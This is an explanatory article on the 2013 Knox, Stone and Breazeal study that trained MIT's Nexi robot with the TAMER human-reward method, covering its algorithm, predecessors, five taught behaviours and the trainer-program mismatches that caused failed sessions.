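# Training the Nexi Robot by Human Feedback: The 2013 Study by Knox, Stone and Breazeal

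## Teaching machines by approval and disapproval, up to 2012

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal reported that a person had used two buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval, to teach a wheeled social robot five ways of moving in relation to an object on the floor. The robot, Nexi, belonged to the MIT Media Lab, where W. Bradley Knox and Cynthia Breazeal worked; Peter Stone was at the University of Texas at Austin. Knox did all the training. Nobody steered Nexi through the movements by remote control or wrote a scoring rule for them.

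In what researchers call interactive shaping, a live trainer watches a machine act and sends positive or negative numbers, called human reward, to approve or disapprove of what it is doing. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of a trick.

### Reward from a program and reward from a person

The method takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have to find its way back to its charging dock. Its *state* is the situation as the machine represents it, such as its position in the room and its battery charge. Rolling forward and turning left are *actions*, and its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A programmer might set the *reward* at 1 for docking and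 0 at every other moment, and let the machine search for the policy that collects the most reward. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. At 0, later reward is worth nothing and the machine chooses only by the reward it expects immediately, which is called myopic learning.

A programmed reward of this kind makes learning slow. When the vacuum cleaner docks, the algorithm has to divide the credit for a single reward among hundreds of earlier moves, most of which had nothing to do with the success. Algorithms usually solve this problem, known as credit assignment, by repeating the task many times. That is easy in a simulator but much harder on a robot, and a self-driving car would have to hit road barriers to learn about them.

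A person watching the vacuum cleaner turn away from the dock can press "bad" straight away. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) makes the same point with checkers. A typical programmed reward for the game stays at 0 until somebody wins, but a human teacher may punish a move that loses no piece because the teacher can see where it leads. Human reward therefore reflects the teacher's judgement about the future, which programmed reward lacks. But human reward is delayed by the person's reaction time, and the reward for the same behaviour can change over time, whereas a programmed reward stays the same. For example, someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall will first reward it for walking up to the wall and later stop doing so.

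For these reasons Knox, Fasel and Stone argued against simply adding the two kinds of reward together, as some earlier systems had done. Adding them would mix a direct judgment of behaviour with a signal that needs long-range credit assignment, and someone would have to decide how many points of score one button press is worth. They presented these arguments as conjecture and said they had not tested them experimentally.

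### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone's own method was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) based it on the assumptions that trainers already consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it, and that their judgement arrives after only the short delay needed to decide and press a button. If both hold, each press fully evaluates something the machine did a moment ago. The machine can then learn by ordinary supervised learning, fitting a function to labelled examples, which avoids the hard part of reinforcement learning.

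The first of TAMER's three steps is credit assignment, over the last second or so rather than a whole history. The designer picks a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. Each recent state-action pair (a situation and the action the machine took in it) then gets credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. In one of the 2009 experiments, the machine acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer's press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, since nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets a quarter of the credit, and the two before that get three-eighths each. When actions come less often than about once a second, people can label each one separately, so this step is hardly needed.

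The reward model, which Knox and colleagues later wrote as $\hat{R}_H$, predicts the human reward for a given state and action. After each press, the algorithm compares the prediction with the reward the trainer sent and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If no press comes, the model stays as it is, because a silent trainer may be content or may have stopped paying attention. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the actions in each state in the order the trainer would. Knox, Fasel and Stone also tried predicting reward from the state alone and saw no appreciable learning.

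In the third step the machine takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{R}_H(s, a)$$

Here *s* is the current state, and "arg max" means "the action for which the following quantity is largest". The formula does not include later states or later reward, so TAMER is fully myopic, with a discount factor of 0. The machine does not have to look ahead because the trainer does, but the trainer has to convey what is right in each kind of situation and cannot just reward the machine for reaching a goal. Knox and Stone examined this trade-off in later work.

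The formula is also unusual in containing no randomness. Reinforcement learners normally try random actions occasionally, since otherwise they might never find a better one. Knox and Stone found that a TAMER learner mostly did not need to. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for turning left and 0.1 for going forward, and the trainer wants the machine to go forward. The machine turns left and the trainer punishes it, perhaps several times, until the prediction for turning left falls below 0.1. The machine then goes forward. Punishment has made it explore where the trainer saw a need. This works only for actions whose value the trainer knows. If a better action has not occurred to the trainer, punishment will lead the machine to it only by luck, and Knox and Stone accepted that such cases require another way of choosing actions.

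### The 2009 tests in simulation

Knox and Stone tried the method on two standard problems. Volunteers watched a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone told them nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of the volunteers for each problem could not program a computer.

Nine people trained Tetris players. After two practice runs each, their third-run learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone set this beside results that other researchers had reported for machines learning from the game's own score:

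| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The learner improved very quickly but levelled off at a low standard of play. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could get it to play any better. Its performance was then thousands of times below that of the best automatic players. The gap at game 3 also slightly overstates the learner's advantage. Knox and Stone mention in a footnote that one version of the relational learner had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers dropped that version because it had lost the skill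 again by the fifth.

Nineteen people trained learners on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car between two hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to get out. Knox and Stone compared these learners with two copies of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. On average, the human-trained learners beat the first copy throughout and the second for five attempts, after which the second matched them. Learners with the five best trainers outdid both copies, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the copy tuned for twenty attempts. A background in computer science made no visible difference, though only four of the nineteen trainers lacked one.

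These experiments support the claim that people can bring a learner to decent performance in very few attempts, though a well-tuned automatic learner will match or far exceed that performance given enough attempts. They are weaker evidence that people can teach whatever they like, because Knox and Stone gave every trainer the same goal, a high score in the game. Over the next few years, TAMER learners also balanced a pole on a cart, played a simplified form of soccer and found their way around a grid, all in simulation. Knox's 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, brought this work together and formally defined the problem of interactive shaping.

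### What people do with a reward button

TAMER assumes that a button press refers to something the machine has just done. Three years before the Tetris results, Thomaz and Breazeal's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* had already given evidence that people do not always use rewards this way. In the study, 18 people played a video game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by a standard method with a discount factor of 0.75. Players could send any reward between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback.

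Many players used rewards attached to objects as hints about what Sophie should do next. For example, 15 of the 18 players at least once rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Baking the cake doesn't involve using either one there, so the reward cannot be praise for something Sophie has done and has to mean "pick this up". In a second experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate way to point Sophie towards an object before it chose its next action, and learning improved significantly on several measures.

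This is a problem for TAMER because it credits a press that means "yes, go on, do that" to whatever came before it. Knox, Fasel and Stone knew of the finding and took it seriously. They compared it to an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. The owner objects to what the dog is about to do, not to the staring. But they saw no obvious way to divide a reward between past and future actions, and the version of TAMER that Nexi later ran credited only past actions.

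Thomaz and Breazeal also found that most players gave more praise than punishment, even early on, when Sophie was getting most things wrong. This could be a problem for methods that rely on punishment to make a learner explore, though perhaps less of one with TAMER. One explanation they considered was that players may have given up on punishment because it had no immediate visible effect, since a learner like Sophie shows the result only when it next returns to the same state. A TAMER learner can change its behaviour after one or two button presses, so its trainers have more reason to keep punishing, but nobody had compared the two kinds of learner directly.

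### Robots before Nexi

Knox and colleagues claimed three firsts in their 2013 paper. They described Nexi as the first physical robot trained with TAMER and the first robot to learn purely from "free-form" human reward, which the trainer gives at will, with no other guidance or evaluation. They also described the study as the first focused demonstration that a person could teach a robot several behaviours with the same algorithm, by changing only the reward and the way the trainer moved the object. No earlier work contradicts the TAMER claim, but the other two need checking against some older machines.

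Knox and colleagues counted two earlier projects that had put learning from human reward on a robot. In one, reported in *Teaching a robot to perform task through imitation and on-line feedback* (2011), León, Morales and colleagues taught a robot arm to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. A depth camera recorded a person doing the task, the system practised in simulation, and the arm then refined its policy while the user commented aloud. The algorithm turned the comments into numbers and added them to a programmed reward. Adding comments to demonstration and simulation cut training time from just under two hours to about one. Human reward clearly helped, but the system also relied on demonstration, simulation and the programmed reward. The voice-feedback part came from a 2010 paper by Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda with the subtitle "training a robot by voice".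 Knox and colleagues cited that paper but did not count it among the robotic projects. Counting it would not have weakened their claim, since its spoken rewards were also added to a programmed one.

The other project is much closer to the Nexi study. In 2011 Suay and Chernova took the learning method that Thomaz and Breazeal had built for Sophie and ran it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which had to sort magnetic objects into two cups. Suay (2016) describes the experiment in a doctoral thesis. All reward came from a human teacher. In half of the trials the teacher could also narrow the robot's choice of actions by clicking on part of the scene, which cut the average training time from 55 minutes to 31 in the harder version of the task. In the other half the teacher could only give reward, so a physical robot had learned from human reward alone two years before the Nexi paper. Knox and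 colleagues called theirs the second such project. Nexi's training differed in being "free-form", meaning that Knox pressed the buttons when he saw fit. Suay, the only teacher in the earlier study, had followed a fixed schedule, responding to each of the first 20 actions and then only after a mistake and for the five actions following it. The difference is real but small, and in both studies the teacher was a roboticist who had helped to build the system.

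The 2013 paper does not mention two older robots. One is Sony's robot dog AIBO. In 2002 Kaplan, Oudeyer, Kubinyi and Miklósi published a way of training it that imitated the clicker training of real dogs, and a patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, gives the details. The trainer says "good" when the robot does something close to the desired behaviour, and the robot responds by trying related ones. When it does the desired behaviour itself, the trainer says "Bravo!" or pats its head, then says the word that will be the command for it. To teach "dig", a trainer might say "good" when the robot sits, keep quiet when it pushes with both front legs, say "good" again when it lifts a paw to wave, and say "Bravo!" when it digs. This is free-form human feedback on a physical robot, and it works for any number of behaviours with no change to the program. Knox and Stone cited the AIBO work in 2009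 and remarked that nobody had evaluated it against an explicit measure of performance.

AIBO, however, was learning something different from Nexi. Its programmers had already written the digging behaviour and a map of which behaviours could follow which. The trainer used praise to pick out a behaviour or a sequence and tie it to a word. The robot did not learn a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it might sense, and the trainer could not punish it.

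The oldest of these machines is relevant to the claim about several behaviours because it learned several distinct tasks by modifying a single innate behaviour. It was a mobile robot into which Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, built a model of animal shaping. Saksida and Touretzky (1997), in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, explain that the innate behaviour was the pursuit of objects, so the tasks were fairly close to Nexi's. Whether the robot counts as a predecessor depends on who delivered the reinforcement and how freely. Even if a person delivered all of it by hand, the robot began with a working behaviour to modify, whereas Nexi began with an empty reward model.

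Both of the wider claims therefore hold only in a narrow form. There is a good case that Nexi was the first physical robot to learn several policies, each from scratch, using only approval and disapproval that a person gave at will. If the robot doesn't have to learn policies or start from scratch, AIBO has a strong claim to have done this eleven years earlier.

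## Fitting the method to the robot Nexi, 2011 to 2013

Nexi was much more elaborate than this kind of training needed. Breazeal's group showed it to the public in April 2008. According to MIT News, in *Meet Nexi, the Media Lab's latest robot and Internet star* (2008), it could slant its eyebrows in anger or raise them in surprise, and a video of its expressions drew more than 70,000 views that month. The robot had hands, video cameras for eyes, an array of microphones, a 3-D infrared camera and a laser rangefinder. *MDS (Mobile-Dexterous-Social) Robot for Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Siegel and colleagues, 2008) described this type of robot as a future teammate for people in eldercare, healthcare and domestic chores.

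Knox joined the group as a visiting scholar in 2011, and the experiments that followed used almost none of this equipment. TAMER controlled only the base, which had two powered wheels and an unpowered third for stability. A Vicon motion-capture system, with infrared cameras placed outside the robot, measured the position and orientation of Nexi and of the object it was supposed to react to. Nexi did not use its own cameras or rangefinder for this. It also checked its own position against the turning of its wheels, but it had only the Vicon data for the other object.

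This arrangement took computer vision out of the problem, so Knox and his colleagues could study the teaching by itself. It also means the results apply to a robot that is given an accurate position for the one relevant object while that object stays within range of the cameras.

### The 2012 prototype

Nexi's first TAMER training predates the 2013 paper. In the two-page *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), Knox, Stone and Breazeal described a prototype in which the robot reacted to the trainer's position. It could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stay still. They taught it two simple behaviours, turning to face the trainer and keeping its distance from the trainer along a straight line, both on the physical robot and in simulation. They taught two harder behaviours, following and avoiding the trainer, only in simulation. Training the simulated robot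 to follow took less than five minutes.

The prototype needed more help from its designers than the later system did. The software could compute many features of the scene, and Knox and colleagues chose a subset for each behaviour. The learner received only the angle to the trainer when learning to face the trainer, and only the distance when learning to keep a distance. This reduced what the trainer had to teach, because a learner that receives only the angle cannot wrongly link feedback to distance. In 2013 the learner received the same two features for every behaviour, which makes that demonstration of flexibility more convincing.

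A later description slightly overstates what the physical robot had learned by then. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, an abstract for a conference demonstration in March 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) wrote that TAMER had taught "the robot Nexi" behaviours such as following and avoiding the trainer. A year earlier they had reported those two behaviours as simulation results. They may have repeated them on the real robot in the meantime, but the abstract gives no details of such a session, and visitors to the demonstration were to train a simulated Nexi.

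### Judging an action before the robot takes it

The more original part of the 2012 paper is a proposal about timing. A TAMER learner learns that an action is bad by taking it and being punished. In Tetris, this means a few badly placed blocks. On a robot, the bad action might be a collision, and even a harmless mistake wastes time because the robot has to return to its earlier position before it can try something else. Knox and colleagues noticed this problem while training Nexi.

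The Sophie study had found that trainers often comment on what a learner is about to do, and Knox and colleagues had seen the same in informal tests of TAMER. The 2012 prototype was an attempt to use this habit.

Nexi spoke the name of its next planned action, such as "left", while it was still carrying out the current one. The trainer had two buttons for praising or punishing the current action and two for the announced one. The algorithm kept a separate record of recent announcements and assigned credit to them the same way it did to real actions. Each announcement that received a reward became a training example consisting of the predicted next state, the action planned for that state, and the reward. These examples were pooled with the ordinary ones. If Nexi announces "forward" when the next step would take it into a table, and the trainer presses the "bad" button for announced actions,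 the reward model gets an example that punishes going forward from that position before Nexi has touched the table.

Announcing actions in advance is, at least in principle, safer than learning by punishment alone, but the design has limits. Nexi announced only one step ahead, so the trainer had only the time of one step to hear the word, picture the result and press the button. The press also had to lower Nexi's prediction for that action below its prediction for another, or Nexi would go ahead anyway. And if Nexi misjudged the state it was about to be in, it would store the feedback under the wrong state.

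The extra buttons add a difficulty because trainers must sort their feedback into past and future. Knox and colleagues hoped eventually to remove the second pair of buttons by having the robot infer the kind of feedback from the pitch and volume of a spoken "no". They also planned to replace the spoken words with movements of Nexi's eyes, head and torso.

They wrote that they expected comparative experiments to show a powerful improvement, and promised to test training with and without feedback on intended actions. No such comparison seems to have been published. The March 2013 abstract does not mention the idea. In the main paper, which won the best paper award at the International Conference on Social Robotics in October 2013, Knox and colleagues still call it preliminary work and again say that they plan to use Nexi's expressive abilities for it. The closest study is *Using Informative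 Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, in which TAMER learners showed their trainers either how confident they were in an action or how well they had done so far. These displays changed how much feedback people gave and how well the learners performed. Neither display showed the trainer what the learner was about to do, however, and the safety benefit remains untested.

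### What Nexi sensed and what it could do in 2013

For the 2013 study, Knox and colleagues replaced the trainer's body with a training artifact, an object that the trainer could move about the floor. The state consisted of the distance from Nexi to the artifact, in metres, and the angle from the direction Nexi was facing to the artifact, in radians. Moving the artifact changed the state at once, so a trainer who wanted to teach Nexi what to do when the artifact was behind it could put the artifact there.

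The learner had no information about anything else, including the walls. Two positions with the artifact at the same distance and angle were the same state, even if one was in a corner, so Nexi could not learn to avoid walls. The trainer therefore had to prevent collisions. One button on the trainer's presentation remote made Nexi stand still and switched learning off. Two more sent rewards of +1 and −1. A fourth turned training on and off without stopping the robot, so that the trainer could watch what Nexi had learned without altering it.

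Without the prototype's backward movement, Nexi had four actions. Each ran for a fixed time before Nexi chose again. Knox and colleagues settled on the durations below after timing problems during training.

| Action | Length of one step | Intended speed | Most movement in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 1.5 seconds | 0.075 metres per second | about 11 centimetres |
| Turn left or right | 2.5 seconds | 0.15 radians per second | about 21 degrees |
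| Stay | 1.5 seconds | none | none |

The last column is the speed multiplied by the time. Nexi often moved less than this because it had to accelerate whenever it changed action. Its first step forward after a turn covered less ground than its second. The state did not include Nexi's current speed, so the learner treated the two steps as identical.

These movements are very slow. Covering one metre took at least 13 seconds, or nine steps, and turning to face the opposite way took about 21 seconds, also nine steps. The slowness gave the trainer time to judge each action and limited the damage from a bad one, but it also made every mistake slow to undo, the problem that had motivated the 2012 proposal.

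### Dividing the credit for a button press

With steps this long, a person can usually tell which action a reward is for. The algorithm cannot, because it receives only the time of the press. As in 2009, Knox and colleagues therefore spread the credit over a window of equally likely delays, here 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and each step gets the share of the window that it fills. (They write the delays as negative numbers, since the algorithm looks backwards from the press.)

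For example, suppose Nexi stops turning left and starts moving forward, and the trainer presses "good" half a second later. The window runs from 0.3 seconds before the change to 0.3 seconds after it. Half of it falls in each step, so turning left and moving forward each get a reward of 0.5. If the press comes *t* seconds after the change, the share that goes to the new action is

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{t - 0.2}{0.6} \quad \text{for } 0.2 \le t \le 0.8$$

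and the old action gets the rest. Before 0.2 seconds the old action gets everything, and after 0.8 seconds the new one does. This protects the learner from the crudest timing error, which would be to credit whatever Nexi was doing at the instant of the press.

Splitting the credit still gives some of it to the wrong action. If the trainer in the example meant to praise the forward movement, turning left wrongly received half a point. If presses were spread evenly over time, 40 per cent of those made during 1.5-second steps and 24 per cent of those made during turns would be split this way. Usually that does little harm, because Nexi often repeats the same action from almost the same place, so both halves go to nearly identical examples. It matters when the action changes. A trainer who knows about the window, as Knox did because he had designed the method, can wait a second after each change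 before pressing. A slower trainer who doesn't know about it could do real damage. For example, someone who takes a full second to react and presses "bad" one second after a turn has ended will punish only the next action.

No one measured the window for the person holding the remote, either. The setting came from earlier work, and Knox and Stone did not always use the same one. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they assumed 0.15 to 0.4 seconds for a simulated robot in a maze of squares.

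Rewards add up within a step. Three quick presses of "good" in the middle of a turn give that turn a label of 3, so a trainer can express strong or weak approval even though each press is worth only one point. In their other experiments, Knox and Stone told trainers that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. In the Nexi study, the colour scales on the plots of learned predictions reach 5 for most behaviours, which suggests that Knox often pressed several times in one step.

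Two gaps in the published account would make the system harder to rebuild. Knox and colleagues list two further credit-assignment settings, *p* = 1 and *c*<sub>min</sub> = 0.5, which they call minor and do not explain. They also do not say whether a step without a button press counted as an example with a reward of 0 or was ignored. Knox and Stone had ignored steps without feedback in 2009 but updated the model at every step in the simulated maze. The choice matters when a trainer gives little feedback, because examples with a reward of 0 would gradually weaken the effect of earlier praise and blame.

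### Predicting reward from the nearest examples

Credit assignment produces a growing list of examples, each with a distance, an angle, an action and a reward. To choose its next action, Nexi must predict the reward for each of the four actions in its current state, which it has probably never been in before. Knox and colleagues used a simple method called *k*-nearest neighbours, which finds the *k* past examples most similar to the current state and averages their rewards. They adapted it in several ways, mostly to limit the influence of a few early or mistaken presses.

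Each action had its own list, so praise for turning left could not change the prediction for turning right. This removed one source of confusion, but it also meant that Nexi could not use the symmetry between left and right and had to learn each side separately.

For an action with *n* examples, the number of neighbours, *k*, is the square root of *n*, rounded down, so it is 1 for up to three examples, 2 for four to eight, and 10 for a hundred. If *k* were always 1, a single accidental press would determine what Nexi did in similar situations unless a closer example was added later. Averaging over more examples reduces the effect of such a mistake. Because the square root grows more slowly than *n*, the neighbours also make up a smaller share of the examples as training goes on, from half of four to a tenth of a hundred, so the learned behaviour can become more precise.

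The method measured similarity as the straight-line distance between two states, after rescaling both features so that their smallest and largest values in training became 0 and 1. Without this step, a radian would count for as much as a metre, and whichever feature covered more units would dominate. The published formula treats the angle as a plain number, even though angles wrap around. If the software measured them from −180 to 180 degrees, an artifact just behind Nexi's left shoulder and one just behind its right shoulder would be at opposite ends of the scale, although they are almost in the same place. Knox and colleagues do not discuss this, and two of the five behaviours they taught depend on what Nexi does when the artifact is behind it.

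Finally, the algorithm shrank the reward of each neighbour towards 0 according to how far away it was. If $h_i$ is the reward of the *i*-th nearest example and $d_i$ its rescaled distance, the full prediction is

$$\hat{R}_H(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i \times \max\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{2},\ \frac{1}{1 + 5d_i}\right)$$

Suppose Nexi has five examples of moving forward, so *k* is 2. The nearest example has a reward of +1 at a distance of 0.1, and the next has a reward of −1 at a distance of 0.4. The first reward keeps 95 per cent of its value and the second keeps 80 per cent, so the prediction is (0.95 − 0.80)/2 = 0.075. Nexi would choose moving forward over an action it had never tried, for which the prediction is 0, but not over a turn with a prediction of 0.1. A model that used only the nearest example would predict 0.95, and Nexi would move forward even if the trainer had given the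 +1 by mistake.

In this example, the first term inside the brackets, the straight line, is larger both times, as it nearly always is. The two terms are equal at distances of 0 and 1.8, and two states within the range seen in training can be at most 1.41 apart. The second term is larger only when the artifact is well outside that range, which is most likely early in training. It is useful there because the straight line falls below 0 at distances greater than 2, which would make a distant punishment count as praise.

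Knox and colleagues introduced the shrinkage so that one or a few strong punishments early on would not make Nexi give up an action. This could happen because an action with only one example has that example as its neighbour everywhere, so a punishment in one spot lowers the action's prediction across the whole floor. Shrinkage only partly prevents this, since a shrunken punishment is still negative and Nexi will still prefer any action it has not tried. It helps once the trainer has punished the alternatives too. If staying still has earned −1 at Nexi's current position and moving forward has earned −1 a long way off, the distant punishment counts for less and Nexi moves forward.

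The method also needed a rule for ties, since all four predictions start at 0. Nexi picked its first action at random and repeated it until the trainer gave some feedback. From then on, whenever several actions tied for the highest prediction, it repeated the previous one. Choosing at random each time would have made Nexi switch constantly in the first minutes, and around each switch a press may be credited to the wrong action. The rule does not cover the case right after the first punishment, when the other three actions tie at 0 and the previous one is no longer among them. Presumably Nexi then chose at random again.

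Nexi's model gave an example from the first minute the same weight as one from the last. Knox and Stone thought that a reward model should give more weight to recent examples, because trainers seem to change their standards as the learner improves. Their usual models did this by adjusting slightly after each new reward. If a trainer began by praising any movement towards the artifact and later wanted Nexi to stop short of it, the early praise stayed on the model's list of examples, and the trainer had to outweigh it with new punishments in the same part of the floor.

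## The day of training: what Nexi learned and why some sessions failed

Knox taught Nexi all five behaviours in one day, while he and his colleagues were still adjusting the system. Several sessions failed, nearly always because the learning program recorded something different from what Knox saw.

### The five behaviours

Knox and colleagues defined the behaviours as follows:

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do |
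|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to face the artifact, drive up to it and stop just in front of it |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the artifact but stop about two feet (60 centimetres) away |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite way from the artifact, then stop; never drive forward |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still while the artifact is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side; never drive forward |
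| Magnetic control | Move as if an artifact near its back were repelling it; otherwise stay still |

The first two behaviors differ only in where Nexi stops, so the correct actions were the same over most of the floor. When Nexi was half a metre from the artifact, though, Knox had to reward moving forward for one and staying still for the other. Looking away depends only on the angle to the artifact.

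In the toy tantrum, Nexi swings back and forth like a child whose toy is out of reach. The state doesn't record which way Nexi last turned, so the model cannot store a rule such as "now turn the other way". The swinging must come from the artifact's position relative to Nexi. Suppose the artifact is 10 degrees to the left of the point directly behind Nexi, and the model makes Nexi turn right there. A full right turn of 21 degrees leaves the artifact 11 degrees to the other side of that point. If the model makes Nexi turn left on that side, Nexi swings back, and the cycle repeats for as long as the artifact stays still.

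Magnetic control has the most parts. When the artifact is behind Nexi's left shoulder, Nexi should turn right, which brings the artifact towards the middle of its back. It should then drive forward, away from the artifact. Once it is far enough away, it should stop until somebody brings the artifact up behind it again. A person holding the artifact can therefore steer Nexi around the room by following it.

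Because TAMER is myopic, Knox could not teach any of this by rewarding the end result. He had to teach Nexi the right action for an artifact on the left, on the right, behind and ahead. Knox and colleagues had described this burden in their March 2013 abstract as having to "micromanage" the learner.

For each behaviour, Knox and colleagues published four maps of the floor seen from above, one for each action, with Nexi in the middle. The colour at each spot shows the reward the model predicted for that action if the artifact were there. Nexi would choose the action whose map shows the highest value at the artifact's location. The maps come from the end of each successful session, when the artifact was always somewhere that should make Nexi stay still.

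Readers can use the maps to inspect what Nexi had learned, which they could not do from a video of a few movements. But the maps show predictions, which the nearest-neighbour method makes for every spot, including those where the artifact never was. A large patch of colour may therefore be based on many button presses or very few. Knox and colleagues also drew diagrams of the desired action in each region, but they did not report how often the learned action matched it.

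### The order of the sessions

The order comes from *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER*, a University of Texas at Austin web page that lists eight recordings chronologically. Knox and colleagues gave the times below for the successful sessions. Active time counts only the minutes when learning was switched on.

| Session | Result | Active training (minutes) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
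| Go to | Success | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Magnetic control, three attempts | Three failures | not reported | not reported |
| Keep conversational distance | Success | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Success | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Magnetic control | Success | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Toy tantrum | Success | 4.7 | 6.9 |

The four later successes took 27.4 minutes of active training in total, almost exactly as long as "go to" took alone. The toy tantrum took the least time, 4.7 minutes. With steps of 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, that gave Knox between about 110 and 190 actions to praise, punish or leave without feedback.

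In the successful magnetic control session, learning was off for more than half the time. Knox and colleagues do not explain why. Knox may have been testing the behaviour, or may have stopped Nexi to keep it from driving into something, because the button that made it stand still also switched learning off.

There were probably more than three failures. Knox and colleagues wrote that they had posted videos of "some" unsuccessful sessions and that "nearly all" of the failures came from mismatches between trainer and program, which would be a strange way to describe three sessions. "Nearly all" also implies that at least one failure had another cause, which they do not describe. These accounts don't contain enough information to calculate a success rate for the day.

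The order of the sessions also affects the claim that Knox got different behaviours by changing only his rewards and his handling of the artifact. During the day the team changed how long actions lasted and what the chosen actions did. They also gave the robot an alarm to signal to the trainer, explained below, which they added after the "go to" session. Knox and colleagues do not say whether the changes to the actions also came after that session, so Nexi's actions may have worked slightly differently in it. The last four successes support the claim better because they came one after another once the alarm was in place. Four behaviours are enough to support it, particularly since "look away" and "keep conversational distance" call for nearly opposite responses to a distant artifact.

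### Two ways for trainer and program to disagree

Knox and colleagues called the main cause of failure a transparency problem. The trainer judges the situation and action he believes he is seeing, but the program applies his judgement to the situation and action it has recorded. If the two differ, the program learns something the trainer did not intend to teach.

One mismatch was the delay between the start of an action and its visible effect. When the program changed Nexi's action, the robot needed a moment to speed up or slow down. Suppose the program switches from moving forward to turning left, but Nexi still appears to roll forward for another half second. (Knox and colleagues do not report the real delay.) Knox approves of the forward movement and presses "good" 0.9 seconds after the switch. The program credits the praise to whatever action was selected 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the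 press. Only the left turn falls in that window, so it receives all of the praise.

The credit window cannot correct for the robot's delay, because it allows only for the trainer's reaction time. A longer window would have caused new errors, since the robot's delay occurs only when the action changes.

The team instead chose actions long enough for a trainer to see and judge. The delay stays the same but takes up less of each step. A half-second delay is half of a one-second step but only a fifth of a 2.5-second turn. The drawback is that the trainer has fewer actions to judge per minute.

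The other mismatch concerned the artifact's position and spoiled more sessions than anything else. Only the Vicon cameras tracked the artifact, so when Knox moved it out of their range, the program kept using its last known position. At first, he had no indication that this was happening.

Magnetic control is an example of the harm this could do. Suppose the program last registered the artifact directly behind Nexi, and Knox then carries it out of range and round to the front. Nexi should now stay still, but the program still has the artifact recorded as behind it, so Nexi drives forward and Knox punishes it. The program stores a punishment for driving forward with the artifact directly behind, even though this is the main action in the behaviour he is trying to teach. He would later have to outweigh this example with new praise, without knowing it existed.

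The fault would also have been hard to spot from Nexi's movements. The program still tracked Nexi's position, so the calculated distance and angle kept changing as the robot moved. Nexi would have responded sensibly, but as if the artifact were still in its old place, which could easily look like slow or erratic learning to someone watching.

To fix this, Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras could not find the artifact. They mention no automatic pause in learning, so the trainer presumably had to hold back feedback until the artifact was in range again. Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions.

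Knox and colleagues note that simulations generally do not have these problems. In a simulation, the trainer usually sees the same state that the learner receives, and actions can begin instantly. Years of simulated TAMER experiments had therefore done little to prepare the researchers for the most common failures on the robot. These failures occurred even though the trainer had developed the learning method himself. Someone who did not know that the cameras had a limited range would have been even less likely to guess why Nexi was misbehaving.

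### How this differs from the correspondence problem

People who teach robots by demonstration face a related difficulty. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) point out in *The Correspondence Problem* that any imitation depends on a mapping between two bodies. When the bodies are alike, the mapping seems obvious, with left arm matched to left arm and tail to tail. It is less obvious when a person walks up to an object to show a wheeled robot how to approach it. Somebody then has to decide which wheel movements count as the same behaviour, and which of the things the person saw correspond to something in the robot's sensor data.

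Training by reward removes half of this problem. Nexi made all the movements itself, so nobody had to translate a human action into a robot action. But the program's record of what Nexi had just done and where the artifact had been still had to match what Knox saw.

Knox and colleagues cite an especially relevant experiment on learning from demonstration. In *Human and robot perception in large-scale learning from demonstration* (2011), Crick, Osentoski and colleagues had people use a web interface to teach a robot to get through a maze. Some saw a detailed video feed, while others saw only what the robot could perceive. The people with the restricted view did worse at the task, but the robots they taught learned faster, performed more accurately and coped better with new situations.

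A likely explanation is that people with video reacted to things the robot could not detect. If a driver turns because of a mark on the wall that the robot cannot sense, the turn looks arbitrary in the robot's data. People with the restricted view could act only on information the robot also had.

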